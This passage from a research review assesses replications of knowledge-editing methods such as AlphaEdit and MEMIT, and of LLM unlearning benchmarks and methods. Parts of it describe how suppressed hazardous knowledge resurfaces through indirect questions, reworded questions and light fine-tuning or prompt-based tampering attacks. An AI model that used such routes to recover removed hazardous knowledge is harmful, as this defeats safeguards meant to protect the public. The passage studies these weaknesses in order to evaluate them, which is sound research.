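None of these retests retuned a method on separate edits to measure how much of its score came from tuning on the test data. Such tuning seems to have been common. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), which introduced MEND, reports all its results on the validation set and notes that this follows past work. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (Gupta, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) states that earlier editing papers tuned and reported on the same data.

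The resulting overstatement should be small, because editing test sets are large and the scores are close to 100%. Suppose 100 settings all have a true success rate of 96% and independent results on 10,000 edits. The formula for the selection effect gives:

2.51 × √(0.96 × 0.04) / √10,000 = 0.005, or half a point.

With 1,000 edits, selection would overstate the success rate by 1.6 points, so it can't explain a fall of 40 or 60 points. It could matter more under stricter scoring, because results vary most when the success rate is near 50%. At that rate, the overstatement with 1,000 edits would be 4 points.

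Gupta and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect. They edited GPT-2's judgements about common sense, such as whether soil absorbs oil. They chose the layers, token position and learning rate on one set of statements and applied them unchanged to another. On GPT-2 XL, their version of MEMIT beat the best fine-tuned model by about 11 points on each of two datasets, and they even used the test statements to choose the stopping point for one of the fine-tuning baselines. Editing's advantage therefore didn't depend on tuning on test data. To calculate what share of the gain survives, they would also have had to run the comparison with the editing settings chosen on the test statements, which they didn't try.

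Some newer work separates tuning from testing. *KLOD* (2026) chose its main settings on 500 ZsRE edits that don't overlap with its 3,000 test edits. But it edits the same layers that Yang, Tang and colleagues selected using 1,000 ZsRE edits, so the choice of layers may not be fully independent of the test data.

### Objections and newer methods

The main objection to the stricter test comes from *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026), which accepts that teacher forcing inflates scores but argues that language models are biased when they grade very long outputs against very short answers. Most editing targets have fewer than five tokens, while the evaluation often lets the model write up to 512. Yang and colleagues' results partly answer this objection, since their judge agreed with human ratings better than exact matching did.

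Reading the full output catches failures that would pass a test that stopped early. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) gives an example of an edited model that states the new fact, then retracts it and answers from its old knowledge. *One for All* (2025) found that MEMIT did fairly well with teacher forcing but much worse when the model had to generate its answers. *EtCon* (2025) took the stricter approach of asking models to reason step by step and judging everything they wrote.

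Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (*CrispEdit*, 2026) used the stricter test on a new method that changes weights only in directions with little effect on the model's general abilities. They made 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers with an instruction before the question, then without one, except in the last column, which gives MMLU accuracy after the ZsRE edits.

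| Method | ZsRE | CounterFact | WikiBigEdit | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.1, 2.9 | 1.2, 0.3 | 9.3, 16.4 | 69.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5, 57.4 | 79.4, 38.4 | 77.0, 28.4 | 69.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1, 48.1 | 74.9, 50.5 | 72.9, 73.9 | 52.7 |
| Improved fine-tuning | 69.5, 25.2 | 61.1, 10.9 | 50.4, 16.7 | 69.5 |
| MEMIT | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 22.9 |

"Improved fine-tuning" is the method from Yang, Tang and colleagues. With an instruction, CrispEdit did best of these methods on all three datasets, and it preserved MMLU accuracy, which AlphaEdit lowered by 17 points. Without an instruction, AlphaEdit did better on CounterFact and much better on WikiBigEdit. CrispEdit was also less reliable when questions were reworded. On ZsRE, its score fell from 80.5% to 69.0% with an instruction and from 57.4% to 50.9% without one.

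## AlphaEdit: an editing method replicated by another team

AlphaEdit is a locate-then-edit method designed to add new facts to a model without disturbing the old ones. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) reported that nearly all of 2,000 edits succeeded in each of three models. In June 2026, Suresh and Hariharan repeated the experiment and got almost the same scores. When they tried newer models and up to 10,000 edits, the method sometimes failed.

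### Protecting old facts with a projection

Earlier methods such as MEMIT look for a weight change that stores the new facts while disturbing old ones as little as possible. There is a trade-off between these aims, and small disturbances build up over many edits. AlphaEdit allows only weight changes that have no effect on a set of protected facts.

As in ROME, a weight matrix W turns each key k into a value Wk. A change Δ leaves a protected key k₀ alone if Δk₀ = 0, because then:

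(W + Δ)k₀ = Wk₀ + Δk₀ = Wk₀

The directions in which a change has no effect on any protected key form the null space, and AlphaEdit projects every change onto it.

In this two-dimensional example, W has a single row, (3, 1), so it turns each key into one number. The protected key is (1, 0). A new fact has the key (1, 1), and its value should become 10.

| Weights | Protected key (1, 0) | New fact's key (1, 1) | Another key (0, 1) |
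|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (3, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Ordinary edit, adding (3, 3): (6, 4) | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Null-space edit, adding (0, 6): (3, 7) | 3 | 10 | 7 |

Only the first weight affects the protected key, so the null-space edit leaves that weight at 3 and changes the second. Both edits store the new fact, but only the null-space edit preserves the protected one.

In the last column, the null-space edit disturbs the unprotected key more than the ordinary edit does. AlphaEdit protects only the sampled keys and combinations of them, so its main assumption is that the sample represents everything else the model knows. Fang and colleagues used 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. With a tenth of that sample, specificity (how often the model still prefers the correct answer on prompts about related subjects) fell from 67.9% to 56.1% on Llama 3 8B. *Moir* (2026) reports a more serious case on Qwen3,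 where AlphaEdit with a sample of Wikipedia text reduced maths and coding scores to near zero, while a different sample kept them close to the unedited model's. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 stayed stable with either sample.

The protection is also only approximate. With so many facts, the protected keys extend at least slightly in every direction, so any change affects some of them. Fang and colleagues therefore treat directions in which the keys extend very little as if they were in the null space. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) measured the resulting disturbance in *BetaEdit* over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. It grew as edits accumulated and was often larger than MEMIT's.

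For a series of edits, AlphaEdit solves:

minimise ‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + ‖ΔP‖²

P is the projection, K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values, and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The first term stores the new facts, the second protects earlier edits, and the third, called regularisation, keeps the change small.

### The original gain

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, making 2,000 edits from CounterFact and ZsRE in batches of 100. They found no decline in general abilities after up to 3,000 edits.

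The AlphaEdit paper's headline result is an average improvement of 36.7%, which it describes in two ways. The abstract presents it as the gain from adding the projection to earlier methods, and the introduction as AlphaEdit's advantage over the best of them. In the results section, the average advantage over the best earlier method is 12.5% for efficacy and 16.8% for generalisation.

### Repeating the original experiment

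Suresh and Hariharan ran the released code with its original settings. The table gives the original CounterFact scores followed by theirs, in percent.

| Model | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 98.9, 99.3 | 94.2, 93.4 | 67.9, 69.0 |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5, 99.5 | 94.0, 94.6 | 66.4, 66.1 |
| GPT-J | 99.8, 99.8 | 96.4, 96.1 | 75.5, 75.7 |

On ZsRE, the largest difference was 2.1 points, in GPT2-XL's generalisation. For efficacy on Llama 3 8B, the gain over the unedited model on CounterFact was:

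Original gain: 98.9 − 7.9 = 91.0 points. Repeated gain: 99.3 − 7.8 = 91.5 points.
Surviving share: 91.5 / 91.0 = 1.01

With 2,000 edits and scores near 99%, even a search over 100 settings would have inflated the score by only about half a point.

The replication confirms AlphaEdit's own scores, but it didn't include any competing methods, so it doesn't test the 36.7% improvement over them.

Two measures of generated text didn't match the original paper's results. Fluency, which penalises repetition, was 8% to 16% lower. Consistency, which compares the model's text with a Wikipedia article about the new answer, was 3.4 instead of 32.4 on Llama 3 8B and 2.6 instead of 39.4 on GPT2-XL. The unedited models also scored far below the original baselines, so editing can't be the only cause. Suresh and Hariharan suspected a fault in the code that generates text in batches. Replacing that code brought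 the unedited models' consistency closer to the published values, but the edited models still wrote incoherent text.

AlphaEdit probably does not always have this effect, since most of its edits passed Ikram and colleagues' test of written answers when the prompt included an instruction.

### Newer models

Rerunning AlphaEdit's original experiments largely reproduced the published figures. Tests that changed the model or the number of edits gave mixed results. Those tests measure how widely the method works, so a failure in them doesn't make the original figures wrong.

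Suresh and Hariharan made 2,000 edits to each of five newer models. The table shows scores, in percent, before and after editing. The first three score columns are for CounterFact.

| Model | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | ZsRE efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 → 92 | 17 → 87 | 85 → 60 | 30 → 88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11 → 97 | 14 → 91 | 87 → 66 | 33 → 93 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16 → 100 | 19 → 89 | 84 → 80 | 41 → 97 |
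| Phi-3 3.8B | 46 → 49 | 45 → 50 | 54 → 50 | 2 → 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 → 45 | 17 → 48 | 86 → 55 | 11 → 0 |

Under CounterFact's lenient scoring rule, a model with random preferences would score about 50%, and Phi-3 was close to that before editing. For the capital of France, Phi-3 gave "Paris" and "Berlin" almost the same tiny probability in this test, although it could write factually sound text. The test probably doesn't measure Phi-3's knowledge properly, so the Phi-3 result is weak evidence against AlphaEdit.

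AlphaEdit failed more clearly on Gemma 2. Suresh and Hariharan fixed an error in how the test read the model's tokens, after which the unedited model gave "Paris" a probability of 20% and "Berlin" 0.01%, but editing still failed. They suspect a step in Gemma 2 that rescales the feed-forward block's output before adding it to the residual stream. This could interfere with storing new facts, but it shouldn't weaken the protection of old ones, because if Wk₀ stays the same, so does its rescaled version. The choice of layers may also have caused the failure, since they chose layers for the new models by a rule of thumb about depth.

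The original paper had already found weaker results outside its three main models. In an appendix, generalisation on CounterFact was 68% for an earlier Gemma model and 65% for phi-1.5, compared with at least 94% for those three. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern after 1,000 edits. Efficacy was above 99% on Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Olmo 3 7B, but generalisation was 90%, 64% and 76% respectively.

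### Up to 10,000 edits

The next table shows CounterFact efficacy, in percent, as Suresh and Hariharan added more edits.

| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT2-XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

They suggest that the null space may fill up at around 5,000 edits, but leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real or an evaluation error. An error is more likely, because AlphaEdit has no step that repairs old edits. At 10,000 edits, about 217 had failed, so at least about 96% of the first 5,000 must have succeeded, compared with 48% when the researchers measured them earlier.

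The 5,000-edit result for Llama 3 8B also looks doubtful. The model's CounterFact scores were at chance and its fluency had collapsed, yet it still scored 0.86 on a test of recognising sentiment in film reviews, down from 0.98 before editing.

Liu and colleagues also tested long series of edits, made one at a time, and counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the most probable of all. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit's efficacy on GPT-J was 95.9% after 5,000 edits and 82.6% after 10,000. On Llama 3 8B, it fell from 97.3% after 300 edits to zero after 5,000, while MEMIT, with a similar term to protect earlier edits, still scored 87.1% after 5,000. Liu and colleagues propose a competing method, but their results support the conclusion that the number of edits AlphaEdit can handle depends heavily on the model.

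### General abilities and refusals

Suresh and Hariharan's tests of general abilities give better evidence of a decline. On Llama 3 8B, the MMLU score was 0.61 before editing, 0.60 after 3,000 edits, 0.52 after 5,000 and 0.11 after 10,000. These scores agree with the original claim up to 3,000 edits, although Ikram and colleagues found a large loss after the same number. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) also reports that Llama 3's general abilities collapse over 10,000 edits.

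Llama 3.2 3B declined much sooner. Its MMLU score fell from 0.54 to 0.16 after 1,000 edits and to 0.09 after 2,000, when CounterFact efficacy was still 97%. The method had stored the new facts but failed to preserve the model's other abilities, well within the number of edits used in the original paper.

The replication also tested AlphaEdit on three benchmarks that had not been used to evaluate it before. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the ending that best continues a text. XSTest mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe, to check whether a model refuses only the unsafe ones. Each cell gives the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, after 0, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 edits.

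| Model | BoolQ | HellaSwag | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79, 0.80, 0.61, 0.08 | 0.43, 0.48, 0.11, 0.08 | 0.84, 0.72, 0.84, 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58, 0.07, 0.08, 0.07 | 0.09, 0.08, 0.08, 0.18 | 0.39, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.62, 0.14, 0.58, 0.58 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.09, 0.08 | 0.42, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| GPT-J | 0.57, 0.69, 0.68, 0.60 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.41, 0.38, 0.33, 0.33 |

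Only Llama 3 8B did well enough on HellaSwag and XSTest at the start to show a large decline. Its XSTest score was between 0.70 and 0.84 for the first 5,000 edits, then dropped to 0.33 at 6,000 and stayed there.

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that refusal behaviour may be less sensitive to editing than knowledge is, because all four models ended with similar XSTest scores. But a score of 0.33 probably means that the model treats every request alike. If a test has equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests and F1 is averaged over the two groups, refusing every request and answering every request both give 0.33. The score therefore doesn't show whether the edited Llama 3 8B answers unsafe requests or refuses safe ones.

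### Whether the projection is responsible

Reproducing AlphaEdit's scores doesn't show whether they come from the null-space projection, so Yang and colleagues switched the projection off on Llama 3 8B while keeping the regularisation. Efficacy, generalisation and specificity hardly changed over most of the range of regularisation strengths. With the default settings, the projection removes only a few dozen directions and leaves most changes almost untouched.

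By contrast, weakening the regularisation made performance collapse. A stricter projection improved specificity but sharply reduced efficacy and generalisation, probably because the removed directions also carry information needed for the new facts. In *AlphaEdit+*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that AlphaEdit performs poorly when new knowledge conflicts strongly with old, and they relax the null-space constraint.

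Suresh and Hariharan didn't run this comparison. They also couldn't determine whether the incoherent text came from the released code or from the editing itself. They didn't examine the internal keys of Phi-3 and Gemma 2 to confirm why editing failed, and they note that a different batch size or order of edits might move the point where performance declines. Fang and colleagues don't appear to have replied publicly to the replication.

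## Text unlearning: scores under reworded questions and changed benchmarks

An unlearned model can fail a benchmark's questions but still give the same facts in answer to reworded questions. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a common method called RMU to make a model forget 25 facts about the Challenger space shuttle disaster. The model still revealed 4% of the facts when the questions named the disaster, and 80% when the researchers added questions that only hinted at it.

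Most retests of unlearning change the questions but keep the same settings. They therefore measure how far forgetting extends beyond a benchmark's wording, and give little evidence about selection effects.

### What the benchmarks count as forgetting

| Benchmark | Material to forget | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about invented authors | The model behaves like one that never saw those authors |
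| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is close to guessing |
| MUSE | News articles or Harry Potter texts | The model can't continue the text or answer questions about it, and shows no sign of having trained on it |
| RWKU | Facts about famous people | The model can't answer questions or fill in blanks about them |

TOFU has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. Researchers train a model on all 4,000 pairs, then make it unlearn the pairs about 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (the forget set). Because the authors are fictional, researchers can also train a comparison model that has had no exposure to the forget set.

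*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes how TOFU compares the two models. For each question, TOFU calculates a truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of wrong and right answers. A statistical test then checks whether the two models' ratios could come from the same distribution, and unlearning passes if the p-value is above 0.1. Failing to detect a difference therefore counts as success. The test is more likely to miss a difference when there are fewer questions, and the smallest forget set has only 40.

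On WMDP, a researcher can compare the probabilities a model assigns to the letters A to D or to the full text of the answers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that this choice can change the conclusion.

For written answers, TOFU, MUSE and RWKU use ROUGE-L, which counts the words that an answer shares with the reference answer in the same order. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can score a wrong answer far higher than a correct one. If the reference answer is "The capital of France is Paris", then "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83 and "Of France, Paris is the capital" scores 0.17.

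### How knowledge survives behind a suppressed answer

An unlearning test has to ask about the same facts the method trained on, so researchers can hold out question wordings but not facts.

GradDiff makes particular words less probable after a particular text, but its objective doesn't require the same change after a different question with the same answer. RMU changes the weights so that text from the forget set pushes a layer's activations in a random direction, which disrupts the answer. This works only if the model's earlier layers distinguish forget-set text from other text. Peleg and colleagues found that their RMU model reacted to every capitalised "Challenger", even in unrelated questions, but not to lower-case "challenger".

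*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) calls this kind of failure form-dependent bias. Its benchmark contains questions about the same people in several formats, one of which requires the model to spell out its answer character by character. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) found that the hidden states of unlearned models kept knowledge that no longer appeared in their answers.

### Small changes to the questions

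In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested forgetting and retention with separate sets of questions. They then made harmless changes to popular benchmarks, using ordinary English questions not designed to trick the model.

One test on TOFU combined a question about a forgotten author and one about a retained author in the same prompt. A model that never saw the forgotten author made up an answer about him and named the retained author correctly. A model trained to refuse questions about forgotten authors refused both. ECO, a method that uses a classifier to detect forgotten topics, answered both correctly and so revealed the forgotten author's name. Scores on the retained questions fell sharply for refusal training and ECO. They hardly changed for gradient ascent, though its scores were lower to begin with.

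Thaker and colleagues changed MMLU, which WMDP uses to measure retention, by replacing one wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the WMDP forget set. They left the right answer in place. The unmodified model generally did slightly better than before, but the RMU model's accuracy fell by 28%, to nearly random. The 28% must be in percentage points, because RMU's published MMLU score was 57.1%. A fall of 28 points gives 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while a relative fall of 28% would leave 41%.

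*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up benchmark with several of the same authors, found a smaller effect. Inserting random terms from a longer list lowered RMU's accuracy from 61.0% to 49.7%. Accuracy for gradient ascent and NPO, a gentler variant, changed by less than a point, so this weakness seems limited to RMU and similar methods.

Hu and colleagues also combined forgotten and retained questions on Harry Potter and RWKU, and scores on the retained part fell by a factor of two to three. It is uncertain how much of this drop comes from unlearning, because they measured each answer's overlap with the unmodified model's answer to the retained question alone and did not report the unmodified model's score on combined questions. In their example, the unmodified model states Euler's theorem quite differently when it has to answer two questions, so its score would have fallen too.

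### Methods that fit the test

Thaker and colleagues argue that vague unlearning targets invite overfitting. If a benchmark doesn't specify exactly what a model should forget, the test questions define it, and a researcher can succeed by fitting a method to those questions. RWKU, for example, gives only the names of people to forget, yet also tests whether the model keeps "neighbouring" knowledge. WMDP counts college virology as knowledge to keep, but RMU lowers accuracy on it from 52.4% to 25.9%. That drop could be an unwanted side effect or a sensible result of forgetting how to make biological weapons.

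They built a filter to show how little is needed for a good score on TOFU. It searches each question and answer for a forgotten author's full name and refuses if it finds one. The filter refused at least 99.7% of the forgotten questions and none of the retained ones. It missed one pair, which gave only the author's surname.

An early version of ECO used a less obvious shortcut. The testing software puts a line naming the subject before each question, and subjects in the retained set often include the word "college". ECO's classifier relied on this word and perfectly separated the retained questions from those to be unlearned. Without the line, its accuracy was 37%, worse than guessing.

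Held-out questions from the same benchmark might not expose such a shortcut. Thaker and colleagues trained their own classifier on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions and used it to block hazardous ones. On the other half, it reduced WMDP biology accuracy to 31.7%, about as low as RMU's 31.2%. But when they trained the classifier on WMDP's collection of scientific articles instead, it couldn't tell hazardous questions from harmless ones. The first classifier worked on new questions only because they had the same format as the ones it was trained on.

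### The worst case over many wordings

Singh and colleagues replaced ROUGE-L with a language model as judge. They wrote 15 paraphrases of every question and also tried each with three retained questions in front of it. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every time. Their main test has 100 questions about lesser-known historical events.

They report that a single wording underestimated what the model still knew by up to 43%, for RMU. This almost certainly means percentage points. In their parallel results for RWKU, the text gives an increase of 17% for the unmodified model, while the table shows a rise from 61.1% to 78.6%, which is 17.5 points or 29%. (Another passage about the same chart as the 43% figure gives the largest increase for any unlearned model as 29%, so the exact number is in doubt.)

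The 43-point gap comes from a short training run of five passes through the data, with one wording of each question. After 60 passes, RMU's worst-case accuracy was 19%, so testing a single wording could have underestimated it by at most 19 points.

Asking many times also raises the score of the unmodified model, which gained 31 points on the historical questions. The next table gives the percentage of RWKU items answered correctly with the benchmark's own wording, then in the worst case.

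| Model | Questions | Fill in the blank |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 61.1, 78.6 | 58.4, 91.0 |
| GradDiff | 0.0, 22.1 | 4.8, 22.3 |
| NPO | 24.4, 50.4 | 33.7, 55.4 |
| DPO | 28.2, 42.0 | 31.9, 48.2 |

DPO trains the model to prefer a refusal to the original answer. Under the stricter test, the reduction for NPO shrinks from 36.7 to 28.2 points on questions but grows from 24.7 to 35.6 points on fill-in-the-blank items, where it also grows for the other two methods. So a test can underestimate what a model still knows by 20 points without overstating the effect of unlearning by 20 points. For safety, though, the remaining knowledge matters more than the reduction, and after NPO a persistent user could still get half of the answers.

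The worst case can also overstate knowledge, much as picking the best of many settings overstates accuracy. A model that guesses correctly 2% of the time would get at least one of 30 independent attempts right 45% of the time. Singh and colleagues reduce this risk by asking for names, dates and places. They criticise TOFU for its many yes-or-no questions, which are much easier to guess.

They also propose a method, JensUn, which trains the model to answer "No idea". GradDiff can keep lowering its loss without limit by making the forgotten text ever less probable, and this can wreck the model. JensUn instead measures the distance between the model's token probabilities P and the target Q by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

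JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The combined value lies between 0 and log 2 (about 0.69) per token, so the loss cannot fall indefinitely, and training changes the model less as it learns to refuse.

On the historical questions, JensUn lowered worst-case accuracy from 76% to 0%, while accuracy on related facts fell only from 60.1% to 56.0%. The researchers chose JensUn's settings using the same kind of test, but that selection can't explain much of the gain. With five equally good settings, 100 questions and a true rate of 2%, the formula for the selection effect gives less than 2 percentage points.

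### Questions that don't name the topic

All the paraphrases in that test keep the original question's meaning. Peleg and colleagues, who include two of JensUn's developers, added two harder kinds of question. An indirect question leaves out the topic's name, for example by asking how many seconds into the flight "the disaster of January 1986" occurred. A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the topic, for example by asking which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.

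The table shows the percentage of Challenger facts that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still revealed. Training used only direct questions in every column except the last, where it also included reverse questions and a wider range of facts to keep.

| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any kind | Any kind, broader training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
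| GradDiff | 0 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 96 | 12 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The test covers only 25 facts, so each one is worth 4 percentage points, but the large differences are clear. RMU failed whether or not training included reverse questions. NPO's failure nearly disappeared when they were included, so it came mostly from narrow training data.

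JensUn++, the team's new version, produces a proper refusal where JensUn often starts with "No idea" and continues with gibberish. The team tuned every method on the Challenger topic, so the table could favour methods that suit it. A larger test, in which the team made three models forget four topics in turn, is better evidence. JensUn++ left only 3% of the facts recoverable in each model, compared with 95% in the unmodified Llama. On Llama, all the remaining knowledge was about the last topic, which the team hadn't used for tuning. Questions in other languages and role-play prompts, which no method had used in training, raised the figures by at most 2 points.

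The main side effect was lower accuracy on other facts about the same people and things, such as the shuttle's earlier flights. Accuracy on these facts fell from 44.0% to 38.7% on Llama and from 38.7% to 29.3% on a Ministral model.

### An independent test of newer methods

Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, applied the worst-case paraphrase test to their own method, ATWU, and a range of others. ATWU starts from the idea that only some tokens in a forgotten text carry the information. Suppressing a name or a date removes a fact, but suppressing "the" or "was" only damages the model's language. It therefore minimises:

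(loss on retain set) + Σ z × (forget loss on each token)

A small scorer, trained during unlearning, computes the weight z (between 0 and 1) from the token's hidden state. A token gets a high weight if the model can forget it without doing worse on the retain set.

In the table, "forgotten" is the percentage reduction in the worst-case score on the forget set, and "lost" is the percentage reduction in the score on the retain set. The TOFU results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the RWKU results are for Phi-3 Mini.

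| Method | TOFU: forgotten | TOFU: lost | RWKU: forgotten | RWKU: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 39.7 | 17.3 | 81.9 | 36.7 |
| NPO | 48.0 | 5.0 | 47.6 | 39.1 |
| RMU | 87.2 | 1.3 | – | – |
| JensUn | 98.0 | 9.6 | 85.4 | 36.1 |
| ATWU | 95.2 | 3.5 | 81.4 | 22.7 |

JensUn's forgetting holds up well. Singh and colleagues used the same model and also unlearned ten people from RWKU. Their worst-case scores fell by 82% on fill-in-the-blank items and 92% on questions, consistent with the 85% here. Their loss of about 30% on retained facts is also similar.

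JensUn's output quality held up less well. On TOFU, a judge preferred the JensUn model's answers to the unmodified model's only 11% of the time, compared with 48% in the original test on historical facts. This may be partly because Yüce and colleagues tuned each method with an automatic score that takes little compute but probably doesn't penalise incoherent answers to general questions.

That automatic score was also a poor measure of forgetting. In a smaller experiment on TOFU, a method called FUNDIAL scored 0.712 on it, almost the same as ATWU's 0.717. But under the worst-case test, the percentage forgotten minus the percentage lost was 35 for FUNDIAL and 78 for ATWU.

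RMU did much better here than in earlier studies, which Yüce and colleagues attribute to tuning every method thoroughly. This doesn't necessarily contradict RMU's failure on indirect questions. Nearly every TOFU question-answer pair contains the author's full name, and a paraphrase usually keeps it, so a method that reacts to names could pass.

ATWU has the best balance on both benchmarks, but this evidence comes from its developers, who ran each final test only once. They didn't use indirect questions, so it's unclear whether ATWU would do better than RMU on those.

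### Whether suppression is enough

A company that serves a model only through an interface could argue that it doesn't need to erase knowledge as long as users can't extract it. That argument is much weaker for a model with public weights, because Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that light further training restores much of the supposedly removed ability. It is also weaker if the company lets customers train the model further or if the weights leak.

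The results for unlearning are more favourable when an attacker can change only the prompt. Che and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions, where the unmodified model scored 70%. After the most effective of five prompt-based attacks, the unlearned models scored 27% to 39%. For RMU, accuracy rose from 26% to 34%.

These figures suggest that suppression works as a barrier, but they come from multiple-choice questions, and a failed attack doesn't prove that no prompt would work. In the Challenger results, even ordinary indirect questions recovered most of what RMU had hidden. Thaker and colleagues point out that restricting access to a model's weights may be more realistic than restricting what people ask it.

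If the aim is suppression, unlearning should also be compared with simpler tools, such as a classifier that blocks hazardous questions or answers. Lizzo and Heck note that such add-on modules are efficient and reversible because they leave the model's weights intact, though they may not guarantee complete removal. Thaker and colleagues suggest calling suppression "censorship" or "alignment" and keeping the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of particular training data. A request to delete someone's personal data calls for unlearning in this narrower sense, so a model that only declines to repeat the data wouldn't satisfy the request.

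## Multimodal unlearning: rankings that depend on the tuning rule

How researchers tune unlearning methods can determine which one appears best. Two studies from October 2026 show this for multimodal models, which read images as well as text. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared the same two methods at two learning rates and got opposite results. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING*, tuned each method separately, but they tried nine times as many settings for some methods as for others and chose the best settings using the same data on which they reported results.

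### One configuration for every method

Researchers often train every method with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. *MMUnlearner* (2025) does this "to ensure fair comparison". Chew and colleagues reviewed eight earlier multimodal benchmarks and found that five used one shared configuration, two tuned each method, and one didn't list its settings. *Confess What You Know* (2026) also uses a single learning rate on the multimodal benchmark CLEAR.

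A shared configuration is fair only if it suits all the methods equally well. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, and a rate that works for one method may be far too low for another.

Chew and colleagues show this by comparing RMU with KL Min, a method that raises the loss on the forget set while keeping the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original. They scored each method on held-out examples, subtracting its accuracy on forgotten material from its accuracy on retained material. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, RMU scored clearly higher at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, where KL Min seemed to have no effect, but KL Min scored much higher at 5 × 10⁻⁵.

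The developer of a new method could therefore report a large gain just because the shared configuration didn't suit the older methods. Chew and colleagues give another example with IDK, which trains a model to answer that it doesn't know. When they used it to remove knowledge about fruits from Qwen3-VL-8B, only the highest of four learning rates worked. The other three left accuracy almost unchanged after eight passes.

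### A search for each method

Their own benchmark, GEMMU, covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. Most earlier benchmarks first teach a model about invented people and then try to remove that knowledge, which is probably easier than removing what the model learned in its original training. In a direct comparison, newly taught knowledge collapsed within the first pass, while the original knowledge faded much more slowly.

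Each concept has five training images and ten test images. The test questions ask about the same facts in different words, both with a picture and in text alone. Chew and colleagues tried four learning rates for most methods, and three values of one further setting for NPO, SCRUB and RMU. They scored every setting after each of eight passes and kept the best by this measure:

(average score on retained training examples) − (average score on forgotten training examples)

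The researchers chose the setting without using the test examples, so the choice did not bias the test scores. However, a setting can score well on the training examples because the model has memorised them, so relying on those scores could lead to a worse choice. The researchers decided against setting some images aside for validation because they had only five training images per concept.

The table averages the six published test scores for forgotten and retained concepts. SCRUB trains the model to differ from a frozen copy of itself on the forget set and to match it on the retain set. MANU removes selected neurons. GradDiff appears in the paper as GADiff.

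| Method | LLaVA: forgotten, retained | Rank | Qwen3-VL: forgotten, retained | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 61, 57 | – | 73, 71 | – |
| GradDiff | 2, 63 | 1 | 8, 61 | 2 |
| SCRUB | 37, 68 | 4 | 16, 75 | 1 |
| IDK | 37, 71 | 2 | 36, 67 | 3 |
| KL Min | 24, 58 | 3 | 71, 72 | 7 |
| RMU | 33, 51 | 5 | 38, 69 | 4 |
| MANU | 42, 46 | 6 | 34, 55 | 5 |
| NPO | 44, 44 | 9 | 36, 35 | 9 |

GradDiff, one of the oldest and simplest methods, has the best balance across the two models. Even so, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about retained images fell from 72% to 48% on LLaVA and from 87% to 57% on Qwen3-VL.

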